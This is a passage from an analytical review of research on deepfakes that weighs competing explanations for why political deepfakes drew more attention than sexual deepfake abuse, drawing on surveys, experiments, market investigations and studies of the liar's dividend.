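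De Ruiter's right protects a male victim as fully as a female one, but Öhman's argument applies less well to him because it depends on what the practice does to women. A law based on consent covers both men and women, which is a reason to prefer it as a legal rule even if Öhman is right about why the practice exists.

Victims' accounts complicate the claim that authenticity is the wrong question. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian victims and 10 perpetrators. Somebody had uploaded fake images of one victim, Taylor (a pseudonym), to a page in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her side hustle. Another woman dreaded having to convince a male police officer that the body in the picture was not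 hers. The researchers list having to prove that images are fake as a harm that leaked real photos do not cause.

The abuse is wrong whether or not anyone believes the image is real, but it can be much worse when people do, and a reliable detector would have helped Taylor. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how often victims are disbelieved in this way.

### Maddocks on silencing

Maddocks's *'A Deepfake Porn Plot Intended to Silence Me'* (2020), which takes its title from the headline of an essay by Ayyub, challenged the division between pornographic and political deepfakes. Drawing on material from Twitter, Maddocks found that both kinds work in similar ways to silence critical speech. She complained that people in power clamoured to combat political deepfakes while pornographic ones were "becoming part of the scenery". She recommended that any response address the inequalities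 that make women the usual targets.

If Maddocks is right, the Ayyub video was a political deepfake. It attacked a critic of India's governing party, but people classed it as pornography because of what it showed. On that view, an analyst who sorts deepfakes by content will undercount attacks on political speech, mainly when the target is a woman.

The argument is strongest for women who speak in public and fits the school cases less well. One perpetrator whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed said he was "only mucking around", and another said his group had assumed the picture would never get back to the woman. Perpetrators have reason to play down their motives, but these men do not seem to have been trying to suppress criticism. Their victims may still go quiet. A woman in the same study gave up social media and group chats. The difference in motive still matters for a threat model, because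 a school has to deter a bored boy, while a journalist may face an organised campaign.

### Women in parliaments

If sexual deepfakes can silence political speech, women politicians should be obvious targets. Before deepfakes existed, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, documented a similar problem in *Sexism, harassment and violence against women parliamentarians* (2016). It interviewed 55 women from 39 countries who had volunteered to take part. Of these, 23 (41.8%) said that extremely humiliating or sexually charged images of them had spread on social media. Some described photomontages showing them naked.

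The figure covers more than doctored nudes, though later writers often cite it as evidence about them. The survey's table refers to images, while the text applies the same percentage to "images or comments". The women were also volunteers, and the IPU did not interview any men for comparison. The survey is more useful on motive. Among the women who had experienced sexist behaviour or violence, 61.5% thought the main aim was to dissuade them and other women from staying in politics, and 41.7% mentioned political rivalry.

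A newer IPU study, *When the public turns hostile* (Bergia and Weinberg, 2026), also surveyed men. It asked 519 members of parliaments about intimidation by the public. In the five countries studied closely, 76% of the women and 68% of the men reported intimidation. In a separate global survey, 22% of men and 15% of women reported offline violence. Women received more of the sexualised abuse, especially online. Hostility is therefore widespread against politicians of both sexes, and the hostility women face differs largely in being more sexual.

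An American count from December 2024 shows how much more that form can affect women than men. The press release for the American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* reports 35,239 mentions of members on eleven websites for sexual deepfakes. Nearly one in six of the women in Congress appeared there, but only one of the 386 men. A mention need not be a separate video, although the release also refers to over 35,000 "instances" of such content. The release states that women were 70 times more likely to appear, while its own fractions give about 64. Either ratio would halve if researchers found a second man, but the imbalance is not in doubt. Party and home state made no significant difference.

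After the project notified the members of Congress, the sites removed all or nearly all of the material about many of them. The project saw this as a disparity of privilege, since a woman without a congressional office could hardly expect such a quick response. This counts against any claim that institutions discount the harm to every woman equally. Rank did help these women get particular images removed, but the sites kept running.

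Stephan collected 100 reported cases of fake intimate images of public officials in 14 countries and argues that debates about AI and democracy largely overlook them. Ninety-two of the cases date from 2022 or later. Stephan cautions that this may reflect better tools or greater press interest, and that the search relied on reports in English. Even so, a researcher looking for AI attacks on politicians before an election would have missed all 100 by leaving out sexual images. In June 2026, ten years after its survey, the IPU published a guide urging parliaments to act faster against the abuse.

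### How observers judge the victims

The most direct test of the low-standing view so far gives it mixed support. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia one AI-generated nude image of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. They asked participants to imagine that someone had used an undressing app to make the image from a clothed photo on social media, then shared it there. Participants rated on five-point scales how much the victim was to blame, how responsible the perpetrator was and how much the victim was harmed.

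Participants did not blame female victims significantly more or less than male ones for the creation of the image, with average ratings of 2.35 for women and 2.42 for men. The researchers had expected women to be blamed more, because of a double standard that condemns women for sexual behaviour it excuses in men. Participants also rated the harm to women slightly higher, at 4.17 against 4.04 for creating the image and 4.22 against 4.07 for sharing it. If observers discounted this abuse simply because the victim was a woman, they should have rated the harm to women lower.

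Other results fit the view better. Whatever the victim's gender, male participants saw less harm than female participants did (3.98 against 4.23 for creating an image, on a five-point scale). This could matter if most of the people who set research budgets and police priorities are men, but a quarter of a point is a small gap to explain years of neglect. American participants blamed victims more than British or Australian participants. They also thought that creating the image did less harm to a Black woman (3.78) than to an East Asian (4.05) or white woman (4.11). Among Americans, standing does seem to affect sympathy, but through race and gender together.

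The fame that gets a victim into the news may also reduce readers' sympathy for her. Lazard and colleagues describe an experiment by Fido and colleagues in which people judged a sexual deepfake more leniently if it showed a celebrity or a man, or if its maker kept it for private use.

These experiments leave a large part of the view untested. The feminist scholars claim that institutions discount sexual harm relative to political harm, but Eaton and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare a fake nude with a forged speech. A better test would ask officials or grant reviewers to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of harm, and would vary who the victims were. Studies cited in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* provide some indirect evidence that the setting matters, since perpetrators and bystanders considered sexual abuse less severe when it took place online.

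### Whether better information would help

According to the amplification view, warnings about the abuse weakened as people passed them on, so a stronger warning, such as a good survey or a well-told story, might produce a stronger response. According to the feminist view, a stronger warning would change little, because the people who received the warnings had norms that made the harm look minor, or had an interest in leaving things as they were. Maddocks said in 2023 that it was hard to imagine solutions that did not challenge cultural norms that "fetishize women's non-consent".

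Writers on deepfakes have repeated the 96% figure since 2019, yet detection research kept focusing on videos of public figures. This fits the prediction, but it would also fit other explanations, including the simple one that researchers kept working on the problem they had data for. Psychologists of risk are also less hopeful about information than the contrast suggests, because telling people about their biases did not help in the experiments of the 1970s.

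The views differ more clearly on remedies. Someone who thinks the signal was weak will want better reporting of cases and surveys of victims, while someone who blames interests will try to make neglect expensive. Stephan describes how payment processors threatened to drop Civitai, a website where people share AI image models, unless it changed its rules on models that people could use for intimate-image abuse. The operators almost certainly already knew what people did with those models. After the threat, Civitai banned 50,000 models, although users moved thousands of them to another site.

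### Men, famous women and schoolchildren

Critics of the view can point out that boys and men are victims too. Four of the 15 victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed were men. Defenders reply that the same norms hurt male victims, because people who believe that men always want sex find it hard to see them as harmed. The slightly lower harm ratings for men support this reply. But if low standing explains the neglect of women and a belief in men's invulnerability explains the neglect of men, the common factor is the sexual nature of the abuse. The view is easier to defend when based on that factor, but it then depends less on the standing of women.

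Famous women pose a different difficulty for this view, because the images of members of Congress came down quickly and the Taylor Swift episode led to a bill within a week. These cases show that a woman's status affects the response, but not that harm to a famous woman is taken as seriously as harm to a famous man. There are few male victims with whom to make that comparison.

The strongest evidence against this view is that lawmakers did eventually act, and in the United States they did more about sexual deepfakes than about political ones. Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* reports that by September 2025 the Take It Down Act was federal law, while bills on deceptive AI in election advertising were still proposals. It calls the response to political deepfakes "piecemeal". The comparison is not entirely fair, because American protections for political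 speech make a law against fake campaign videos harder to write. Still, if Congress had not cared about the victims, it could easily have done nothing.

Defenders of this view answer that the law changed once the victims were schoolchildren, whom nobody could accuse of inviting the abuse. On this reading, the norms stayed the same but the victims were more sympathetic. Senator Cruz's choice of a schoolgirl to represent his bill suggests that he saw the advantage of a sympathetic victim. But the school cases became known at about the same time as the images of Swift, and after the tools had become far cheaper, so the timing cannot show which of these moved legislators. Researchers could isolate the effect of age by describing the same abuse to different participants, without images, and changing only whether the victim is 14 or 34.

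## The view that harm follows attackers' incentives

Amplification and the low standing of victims explain the gap by how people reacted to deepfakes. A third explanation is based on the incentives of the people who make them. On this view, people misuse AI where doing so is cheap, somebody wants the result and punishment is unlikely. Fake nudes would therefore have spread faster than forged speeches even if the public had been unbiased and newspapers had covered each in proportion to its harm.

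### Two attacks, link by link

To swing an election, a forged video of a candidate taking a bribe has to look convincing and reach many voters. Those voters have to still believe it on election day, despite denials and fact-checks. The video also has to change enough votes, not counting those of people who already planned to vote against the candidate.

A boy who wants to humiliate a classmate with a nudify app only has to share the picture in a group chat of people who know her. They don't have to believe the picture is real.

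The chances in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if all earlier steps have succeeded.

| What has to happen | Forged video of a candidate | Fake nude of a classmate |
|---|---|---|
| The maker gets a usable result | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The intended audience sees it | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Viewers believe it | 0.5 | not needed |
| They still believe it on election day | 0.3 | not needed |
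| It has the intended effect | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| All of these together | 0.0007, about 1 in 1,500 | 0.65, about 2 in 3 |

With these numbers, the fake nude is almost a thousand times as likely to work as the video. Someone who thinks the video's chances are too low could raise the last four to 0.3, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The video would then succeed about once in 44 attempts, and the nude would still be almost 30 times as likely to work.

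Most of the difference in the table comes from the political attacker's need to reach a large audience and change votes. A flawless video that every viewer believed at first would only double that attacker's chance of success. If the example is even roughly right, better image quality does little to help the political attacker.

The table leaves out another condition, that the false part of a fake has to matter. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) sorted AI-generated claims by their risk of harm and found seventeen with little or no potential to misinform, because they were only narrowly inaccurate. In one case, the images were artificial, but eyewitness evidence suggested they matched what had happened.

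A government could make a thousand videos. A thousand independent tries at 1 in 1,500 would give it nearly an even chance of at least one success, but these tries would not be independent, because the videos would compete for the same voters' attention and face the same fact-checkers. The table also leaves out the size of the harm. A stolen election could easily be more than a thousand times as bad as one humiliation, so the table suggests which attack is rewarding to attackers but doesn't show which deserves more worry.

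Political attackers can improve their odds by choosing a more modest goal than deception. In *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), 72 people in Taiwan and India described how campaigns, influencers and fact-checkers dealt with generative AI around the 2024 elections. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, said his team had deliberately made an AI image of a candidate look like a cartoon. People who liked the message did not care whether the picture was real. An openly artificial image does not have to be believed or survive a fact-check, so the attack has two fewer steps that can fail.

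If this is typical, elections should produce plenty of political AI content but little deception. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviewed known uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found that half were not deceptive. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 posts that X users had flagged as misleading and found that the AI-generated ones focused on entertainment more often than the others did. Both collections include only cases that someone noticed, so the most successful deceptions are the most likely to be missing.

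### What AI adds to a lie

An attacker also compares a deepfake with other ways to get the same result. During the Israel–Hamas war in 2023, one influential video appeared to show the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un blaming Joe Biden for the fighting. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) explains that somebody had added false captions to footage of a 2020 speech. This required no AI and could deceive viewers who did not understand Korean.

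Old photographs work in the same way. Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, a forecast for NATO's centre on strategic communications, describes a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman that circulated as a picture of the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was born four years after it was taken. Hwang compared such tricks with a good deepfake, which then required training data, technical staff and up to eight processors at a few thousand dollars each. He concluded that the benefit of deepfakes to a disinformation campaign did not yet outweigh their cost. In a second paper, for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, he added that propagandists had to worry about how long a model took to train and about leaving traces that would identify them.

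Those costs have fallen greatly since 2020, as Hwang expected. The substitution argument still holds if the cheap alternative works about as well as AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimated that content similar to the deceptive items in its collection would have been cheap to make without AI. But this estimate covers only production cost and does not show that the substitutes would have fooled as many people.

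The argument is also hard to test by counting political deepfakes. If deepfakes become as easy to make as false captions, propagandists will use more of them, but harm will increase only if the new fakes persuade people whom the old ones did not.

Makers of fake nudes had no substitute this good. A propagandist can use any story that damages the candidate, but a boy who wants a nude picture of a particular classmate cannot use a picture of somebody else. Before AI, he could look for a leaked photo, which usually did not exist, or paste her face onto another body by hand. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the change to 2023, when general-purpose AI models let anyone target any woman. AI therefore gave the boy a new ability but only slightly improved what the propagandist already had.

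### Is misinformation short of supply?

The best-known argument that AI would add little to political deception is that people could already find as many false stories as they wanted. Simon, Altay and Mercier made this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), responding to predictions that AI would flood the world with false stories. They argued that producing more would increase consumption only if there was unmet demand, and they saw no evidence of any. False stories were already abundant and free, yet the average internet user consumed very few. A small group of very active users consumed most of them, typically seeking them out because they distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan.

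The three researchers gave similar answers about quality and personal targeting. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. By one estimate they cited, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news before the balance shifted toward misinformation. AI also makes it cheaper to write a message for one voter, but not to deliver it to her. They cautioned that most of their evidence came from rich democracies. They also warned that excessive alarm could overshadow other problems, including nonconsensual pornography.

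Two of them, Simon and Altay, maintain in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), written after the 2024 elections, that the predicted effects did not occur. They rely more heavily on research into persuasion. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in US general elections. In another study, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

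An average effect of zero does not rule out a large effect from a single fake. Those experiments tested ordinary campaign messages, not a forged scandal released two days before a close vote. Daepp and colleagues point out that single pieces of information have suddenly reversed political fortunes. The experiments do make it unlikely that a steady stream of middling fakes will move many votes.

Simon and Altay also concede more than the 2023 article did. They accept that conversations with chatbots can change people's opinions considerably, though drawing voters into one still costs more than reaching them by ordinary campaigning. They also accept that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates. In a footnote, they grant that propagandists may see little reason to settle for crude fakes when they can make convincing ones in minutes, but they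 leave open whether the more polished fakes would persuade more people or look too perfect to trust.

Daepp and colleagues accept that deceptive deepfakes were rarer than expected but dispute the reason. The creators they interviewed in India mostly feared the law and losing their reputations. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said that people in his small industry would stop giving him work if they caught him doing something shady. The founder of an AI company began putting a visible watermark on his work after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry. In Taiwan, sharing a deepfake of a candidate could lead to prison.

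People who sell content to politicians have good reason to tell an interviewer that they behave well, so these accounts probably overstate their restraint. The accounts still fit the broader incentives view, although in them the risk of punishment deters people more than the difficulty of reaching an audience. This matters for prediction because difficulty with distribution should hinder everybody, whereas fear of the law does not stop a foreign agency or a troll with a disposable account. The interviews suggest that such anonymous operators valued AI mainly for other things, such as writing fluently in several languages or rewording one post hundreds of times so that it looked like the work of many people.

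### The business of fake nudes

Fake nudes acquired a mass market of strangers paying by the picture, but political deepfakes never did. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, by its co-founder and the investigator Santiago Lakatos. They reviewed 85 nudify websites by hand and estimated that the sites together might take in up to $36 million a year. The figure is a first estimate and an upper bound, because the owners mostly hide who they are.

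The sites depended on ordinary companies. Mantzarlis and Lakatos inferred from the source code that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments via PayPal, Coinbase or Telegram, directly or through an intermediary. These services make the purchase feel normal, and a boy who would never download software from a forum can sign in with the account he uses for homework.

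Estimates of the audience depend on which sites researchers include. Indicator counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. In 2026 ISD found 181 sites with a combined average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month. Its list includes face-swap tools and general image editors without safeguards, so some visitors were not looking for sexual images, and people who used several sites may have been counted more than once. Even a quarter of that figure would be a large audience for tools that make nude images of people without their consent.

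The sellers also pay other people to find customers. One site offers up to 40% of the revenue from each referral and claims to have paid out $2.6 million. Patane, of the network-analysis company Graphika, could not verify that figure in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*. Patane also traced about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated, that posted more than 74,000 advertisements for one service in eleven months. Other promoters planted documents full of search terms on the websites of Harvard Business School and several US state agencies so that the documents would rank highly on Google.

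The traffic data suggest that sellers were mostly meeting demand, not creating it through all this advertising. For the ten most visited sites, ISD attributes 52.5% of visits to people who went straight to the address and 25% to unpaid search results. Most of the visits through search came from people who were already looking for something of the kind. Display advertisements and social media together brought in only about 6%. Some of the direct visitors presumably saw an advertisement first and came back later, so these shares understate the effect of marketing.

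Sellers run little risk. According to ISD, the owners of one of the busiest sites had registered companies in Belize and in England, where the addresses they used included a residential one in Norwich. The site's terms of service invoke Estonian law. Operators often run several sites, so customers can switch to another if one closes. In 2026, investigators also found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores.

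### Putting the view to the test

Like the amplification view, this one can seem to explain any outcome, since anyone can call a common crime easy and a rare one hard after the fact. A better test is whether behaviour changes when a crime becomes easier or harder to commit. The Grok episode of winter 2025–26 came close to such a test, because for a few weeks anyone on X could reply to a woman's photo and ask the chatbot to undress her. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts asking for changes to a woman's clothes or appearance between November and the end of March, most of them between late December and 11 January. X restricted image editing to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards five days later. In March people made only about 15,000 such requests.

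The timing fits the view well, although press attention peaked in the same weeks and may have both attracted and deterred users. Thousands of people also kept asking in public for something the chatbot no longer produced, apparently without fear of punishment.

Their confidence points to a weakness in the explanation, which takes the demand for such images and the low risk of punishment as given, though both need explaining. The risk is low partly because police forces were reluctant to take complaints and legislators took years to act, which the feminist scholars set out to explain. The view also doesn't explain why the users wanted to degrade women in particular. It does describe how an attacker chooses under those conditions better than its rivals do.

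The view explains less well why forecasters were looking elsewhere. Comparing the two attacks required no data from after 2019, and people were already making the half of the comparison that concerned political deepfakes. Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019) reported that security experts thought deepfakes offered propagandists little advantage. Hwang wrote in 2020 that "propagandists are pragmatists", a line The New Atlantis later quoted against what it saw as an industry of alarm. Others knew the argument and rejected it, as Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* did in a reply to Hwang and another sceptic.

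Even the sceptics applied the reasoning only to propaganda. Hwang mentions the Reddit forum and FakeApp only to show that the tools were getting easier to use. His paper was about disinformation, so he had no need to ask what the forum's users gained that they could not get another way. That question might have led him to predict the nudify market, since people had rushed to use DeepNude eleven months before he published.

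Defenders of the incentives view can extend it to the forecasters, who also had to build careers and find data. Those incentives would explain why a researcher chose to study forged speeches once funders and editors were rewarding the topic, but not why funders and editors began rewarding it.

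## The view that the attention to politics was justified

Funders and editors may have rewarded work on political deepfakes because the danger warranted it. Defenders of the early focus on politics can accept that fake nudes have hurt far more people so far and still argue that one discredited election would outweigh thousands of individual injuries, or that the warnings helped prevent that outcome. They can also argue that deepfakes damage politics in ways that a list of incidents would not show.

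### How likely a discredited election has to be

The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. To compare a stolen election with a fake nude, we also need a common unit of harm. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

Suppose a country has 50 million adults and holds a national election every four years, and that 20,000 people a year suffer serious synthetic intimate-image abuse, or 80,000 between elections. Suppose also that if a deepfake discredited an election, the unrest and lost faith in voting would harm each adult one-fiftieth as much as the abuse harms a victim. The total harm would then equal that of 1 million cases of abuse. The two risks would be equal if the chance of this happening were 8% per election, since 8% of 1 million is 80,000.

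That result depends heavily on the one-fiftieth, which nobody knows how to measure:

| Harm to each adult, relative to one victim of abuse | Loss from a discredited election | Chance per election at which the risks are equal |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 10 million units | 0.8% |
| One-fiftieth | 1 million units | 8% |
| One five-hundredth | 100,000 units | 80% |

If the chance is estimated at 2% and the top row is right, the election is the larger risk, with an expected loss of 200,000 units against 80,000 for the abuse. On either of the other rows, the abuse is the larger risk. A defender of the political focus can increase the loss by including a coup or a civil war, but then has to use the smaller chance of those events.

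Past elections do little to settle whether the attention to politics was justified. If every election carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 60 elections without one. Ruling out a 0.8% chance with the same confidence would take about 375 elections without a disaster, and the technology would change completely in the meantime. Defenders can therefore say that a few quiet years don't refute them, but they also can't show that the chance is above 0.8%.

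The relevant chance is also limited to elections that voters would have accepted without the deepfake. If a losing candidate could have caused the same crisis with a falsely captioned old video, the deepfake made no difference to the outcome.

Some people will reject the method itself because it treats fifty mildly harmed voters as equivalent to one girl who stops going to school. Anyone who thinks small harms to many people can't add up to a grave harm to one will rank intimate-image abuse first on every row.

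### What the next million would prevent

Even if the election is the larger risk, extra money may prevent more harm if it is spent on the smaller one. Suppose the top row of the table is right, the chance is 2%, and a government agency has an extra €1 million. Spending it on another detector of forged speeches might lower the chance from 2% to 1.99%, which would prevent an expected 1,000 units of harm. If spending it on blocking nudify sites would stop 3% of the abuse, that would prevent 2,400 units, so the agency should fund the blocking.

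If the agency can train election officials to answer a forgery within the hour, and this lowers the chance to 1.9%, the training prevents 10,000 units and should come before both of the other projects. A measure's priority depends on how much it would prevent, which usually declines as more people work on the same problem. The first detector may catch most crude fakes, while the two-hundredth improves only slightly on the one before. The many existing papers on forged videos of public figures are therefore a reason to expect less from the next one.

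Raza claims that additional effort on voice-clone calls, intimate images or fakes in private messages would reduce observed harm more than the same effort on public figures. This is plausible, but Raza doesn't measure it. Counting only observed harm also settles part of the question in advance, because it excludes catastrophes that haven't happened. Raza says that research on fake intimate images is hard to start because researchers can't share collections of them as they do videos of politicians. Early spending on that research might therefore achieve less than later spending of the same amount.

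Raza finds little support for the idea that a detector able to catch the best fake of a president could also catch a cheap fake of a pupil. If it could, work on political video would protect everyone and there would be no trade-off. But detectors lose accuracy even when researchers move them from one collection of public-figure videos to another, and almost none of the papers Raza collected offer evidence that they work on other kinds of fake.

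### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it and prevented what it predicted. On this view, warnings about political deepfakes led platforms, officials and newsrooms to prepare, and deepfakes did little harm in the elections that followed because those preparations worked.

Technology companies and US states made formal preparations for political deepfakes. In February 2024, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* at the Munich Security Conference. The accord covers faked recordings and images of candidates and election officials, as well as false information about how to vote. By April 2026, more than two dozen US states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*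 (2026). Most of these laws only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI, a requirement that a foreign forger can ignore.

It is much harder to find out what the companies did after signing the accord. In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, compared the companies' own reports with the accord's eight commitments. While 85% of the companies gave a US senator some information, only 12 of the 27 answered the institute's request. Across three opportunities to report, companies addressed about two-thirds of the commitments on average. X told the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific measure. The accord had no agreed metrics and gave outsiders no way to audit the companies. The Brennan Center prefers binding rules to voluntary pledges, so it may judge the companies strictly,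 but the gaps in the reports are real. The center also holds that the threat is "far from overstated" and that the tactics of 2024 are probably just the beginning.

A list of preparations is not enough to show that a forecast prevented the harm it predicted. Its defenders could look for a fake that a platform stopped before it did harm, or compare similar elections to see whether fakes did more damage in the less prepared ones. They would also have to show that the warnings caused the preparations, because newsrooms were checking doubtful recordings long before deepfakes existed.

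Raza offers three replies to the argument. First, people, not detectors, caught the known fakes. A video that "revived" Suharto, the late Indonesian dictator, spread widely before users and journalists identified it. Fact-checkers questioned the Šimečka recording because of its context, and reporters and police, who used subpoenas, traced the Biden robocall. Second, the major platforms' transparency reports for 2024 describe how they enforced their content rules, but don't document detectors being used on the scale the argument requires. Third, nobody has published a record of fakes that detection suppressed and that would otherwise have caused the predicted disaster. Raza thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say the research deterred attacks.

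These replies are good against the claim that detector research kept elections safe, but much weaker against the claim that newsrooms and officials were ready. Journalists had also read the warnings, and perhaps written some of them, so their success in catching the fakes is consistent with preparation having worked. Asking for a record of suppressed fakes is also an impossible test of deterrence, because a propagandist who decides not to make a fake leaves no record.

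Interviews can sometimes find people who were deterred. The political content makers in India interviewed by Daepp and colleagues said they feared the law and losing their reputations, which is some evidence of deterrence. However, the founder who began watermarking his work did so after the outcry over a fake of an actress, not after a warning about elections.

Experiments have produced mixed results on how much a prepared newsroom can limit the damage from a deepfake. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake videos of sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. The videos substantially damaged politicians' reputations, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes American and Dutch experiments in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the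 reputations. Most of the damage in those experiments faded on its own within a week. If that is typical, newsrooms can do least about a fake that appears just before the vote, which is also when a forger has most reason to release it.

A similar dispute followed the year 2000 computer problem. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January. People still disagree about whether the repairs worked or the experts had exaggerated. Sceptics note that countries that spent far less also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and received corrected software from abroad.

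Programmers fixing the Y2K bug in the 1990s could set a computer's clock forward, watch the old program fail and then watch the repaired one work. People who warn about deepfakes have no test this direct. The nearest equivalent for elections would be an exercise in which trained and untrained newsrooms receive the same forged recording and have an hour to decide what to publish. If the trained newsrooms did better, this would show that preparation can work, but not that anyone would have attacked.

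### Genuine recordings that people dismiss as fake

Political deepfakes may also do damage without a decisive incident, and awareness of them may do damage even when no deepfake is involved. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by falsely dismissing genuine evidence as fabricated, which becomes easier once everybody knows that good fakes exist. Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford's law school, considers this a greater danger than people being fooled by fakes, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, published in September 2026.

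Such cases are easy to find. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow note in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) that in January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters called the video in which he conceded the election a deepfake. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the officer who had arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". According to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), an allegation that a video showing Gabon's president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

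*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a calculation about how likely a recording is to be genuine. In an invented example, 190 of 200 damaging recordings of politicians are genuine and 10 are fake. A detector passes all the genuine ones and misses half of the fakes, so 195 pass and five of those are fake. A viewer who knows only that a recording passed should think there is a 2.6% chance that it is fake, so a politician who falsely calls it fake is unlikely to be believed. But if the viewer believes that half of all such recordings are fake, the same reasoning gives a chance of one in three, which makes the politician's lie more plausible even if the viewer's belief is wrong.

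Defenders of detection research can also make a better argument from the calculation than from the number of fakes detectors have caught. A detector that missed only one of the ten fakes would cut the viewer's doubt to about 0.5%, which would protect genuine recordings from disbelief, at least among people who trusted the detector.

Cameras that attach a cryptographic signature to their recordings would also help, but they would make unsigned recordings more suspect. If 171 of the 190 genuine recordings carried a signature, nobody could plausibly deny those. Among the 24 unsigned recordings that passed the detector, five would be fake, or about 21%. It would then be easier to accuse a bystander who filmed a beating on an old phone of lying.

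The main evidence on whether voters reward such lies comes from five online experiments that Schiff and colleagues ran with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely called the story misinformation, in a statement that the researchers had written. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

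Lying about written reports raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations when the lie stressed uncertainty and 0.21 when it blamed opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers in this field call 0.2 a medium effect. In the February 2021 experiment, about 44% of readers opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% who opposed one who lied.

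The results for video were different, with only one of four tests showing a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for politicians who blamed their opponents. That test took place in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. These results are a problem for the argument, because deepfakes were expected to make video in particular easy to deny. They could be out of date, however, because the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments that used video, and convincing AI video has become common since.

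Schiff and colleagues also compared falsely claiming misinformation with other responses to a written report. The false claim beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations but a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so much of the dividend may be what politicians have always gained from denying things. Compared with silence, the false claim did not lower people's general trust in the media. In one experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain, which was already small.

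Later evidence suggests that politicians can also protect their reputations by falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. For *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people, recruited in German and mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians giving a slurred speech. The participants read that the politician was allegedly drunk, and then read either the politician's apology or the politician's false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they made the false claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. The false claim also made participants more inclined to think that the clip was manipulated.

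The gap is large, but the experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing. An apology admits to being drunk at work, so part of the gap is probably damage done by the confession. Increased suspicion of the clip accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. The participants also had no stake in Texas or Connecticut politics and had probably never seen either politician before, which may have made the lie easier to accept.

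Experiments by Ternovski and colleagues complicate the defense of the warnings, because they suggest that warning people about deepfakes may also make them distrust real videos. In 2020 they showed 1,396 Americans an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake of it, and half of each group first read a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning made people more likely to call the deepfake fake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. But it had at least as strong an effect on the real video, at 0.73 points, so it made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting fakes.

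In a second experiment, 1,925 people watched real footage from 2002 in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who thought the video was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also reduced by 14.1 percentage points the share who accepted that Romney had ever supported access to abortion. The warning appeared directly above the video, so a newspaper article read the week before would presumably have less effect. Still, if alarm about deepfakes makes genuine recordings easier to deny, the warnings have helped cause some of the damage that seems to justify them.

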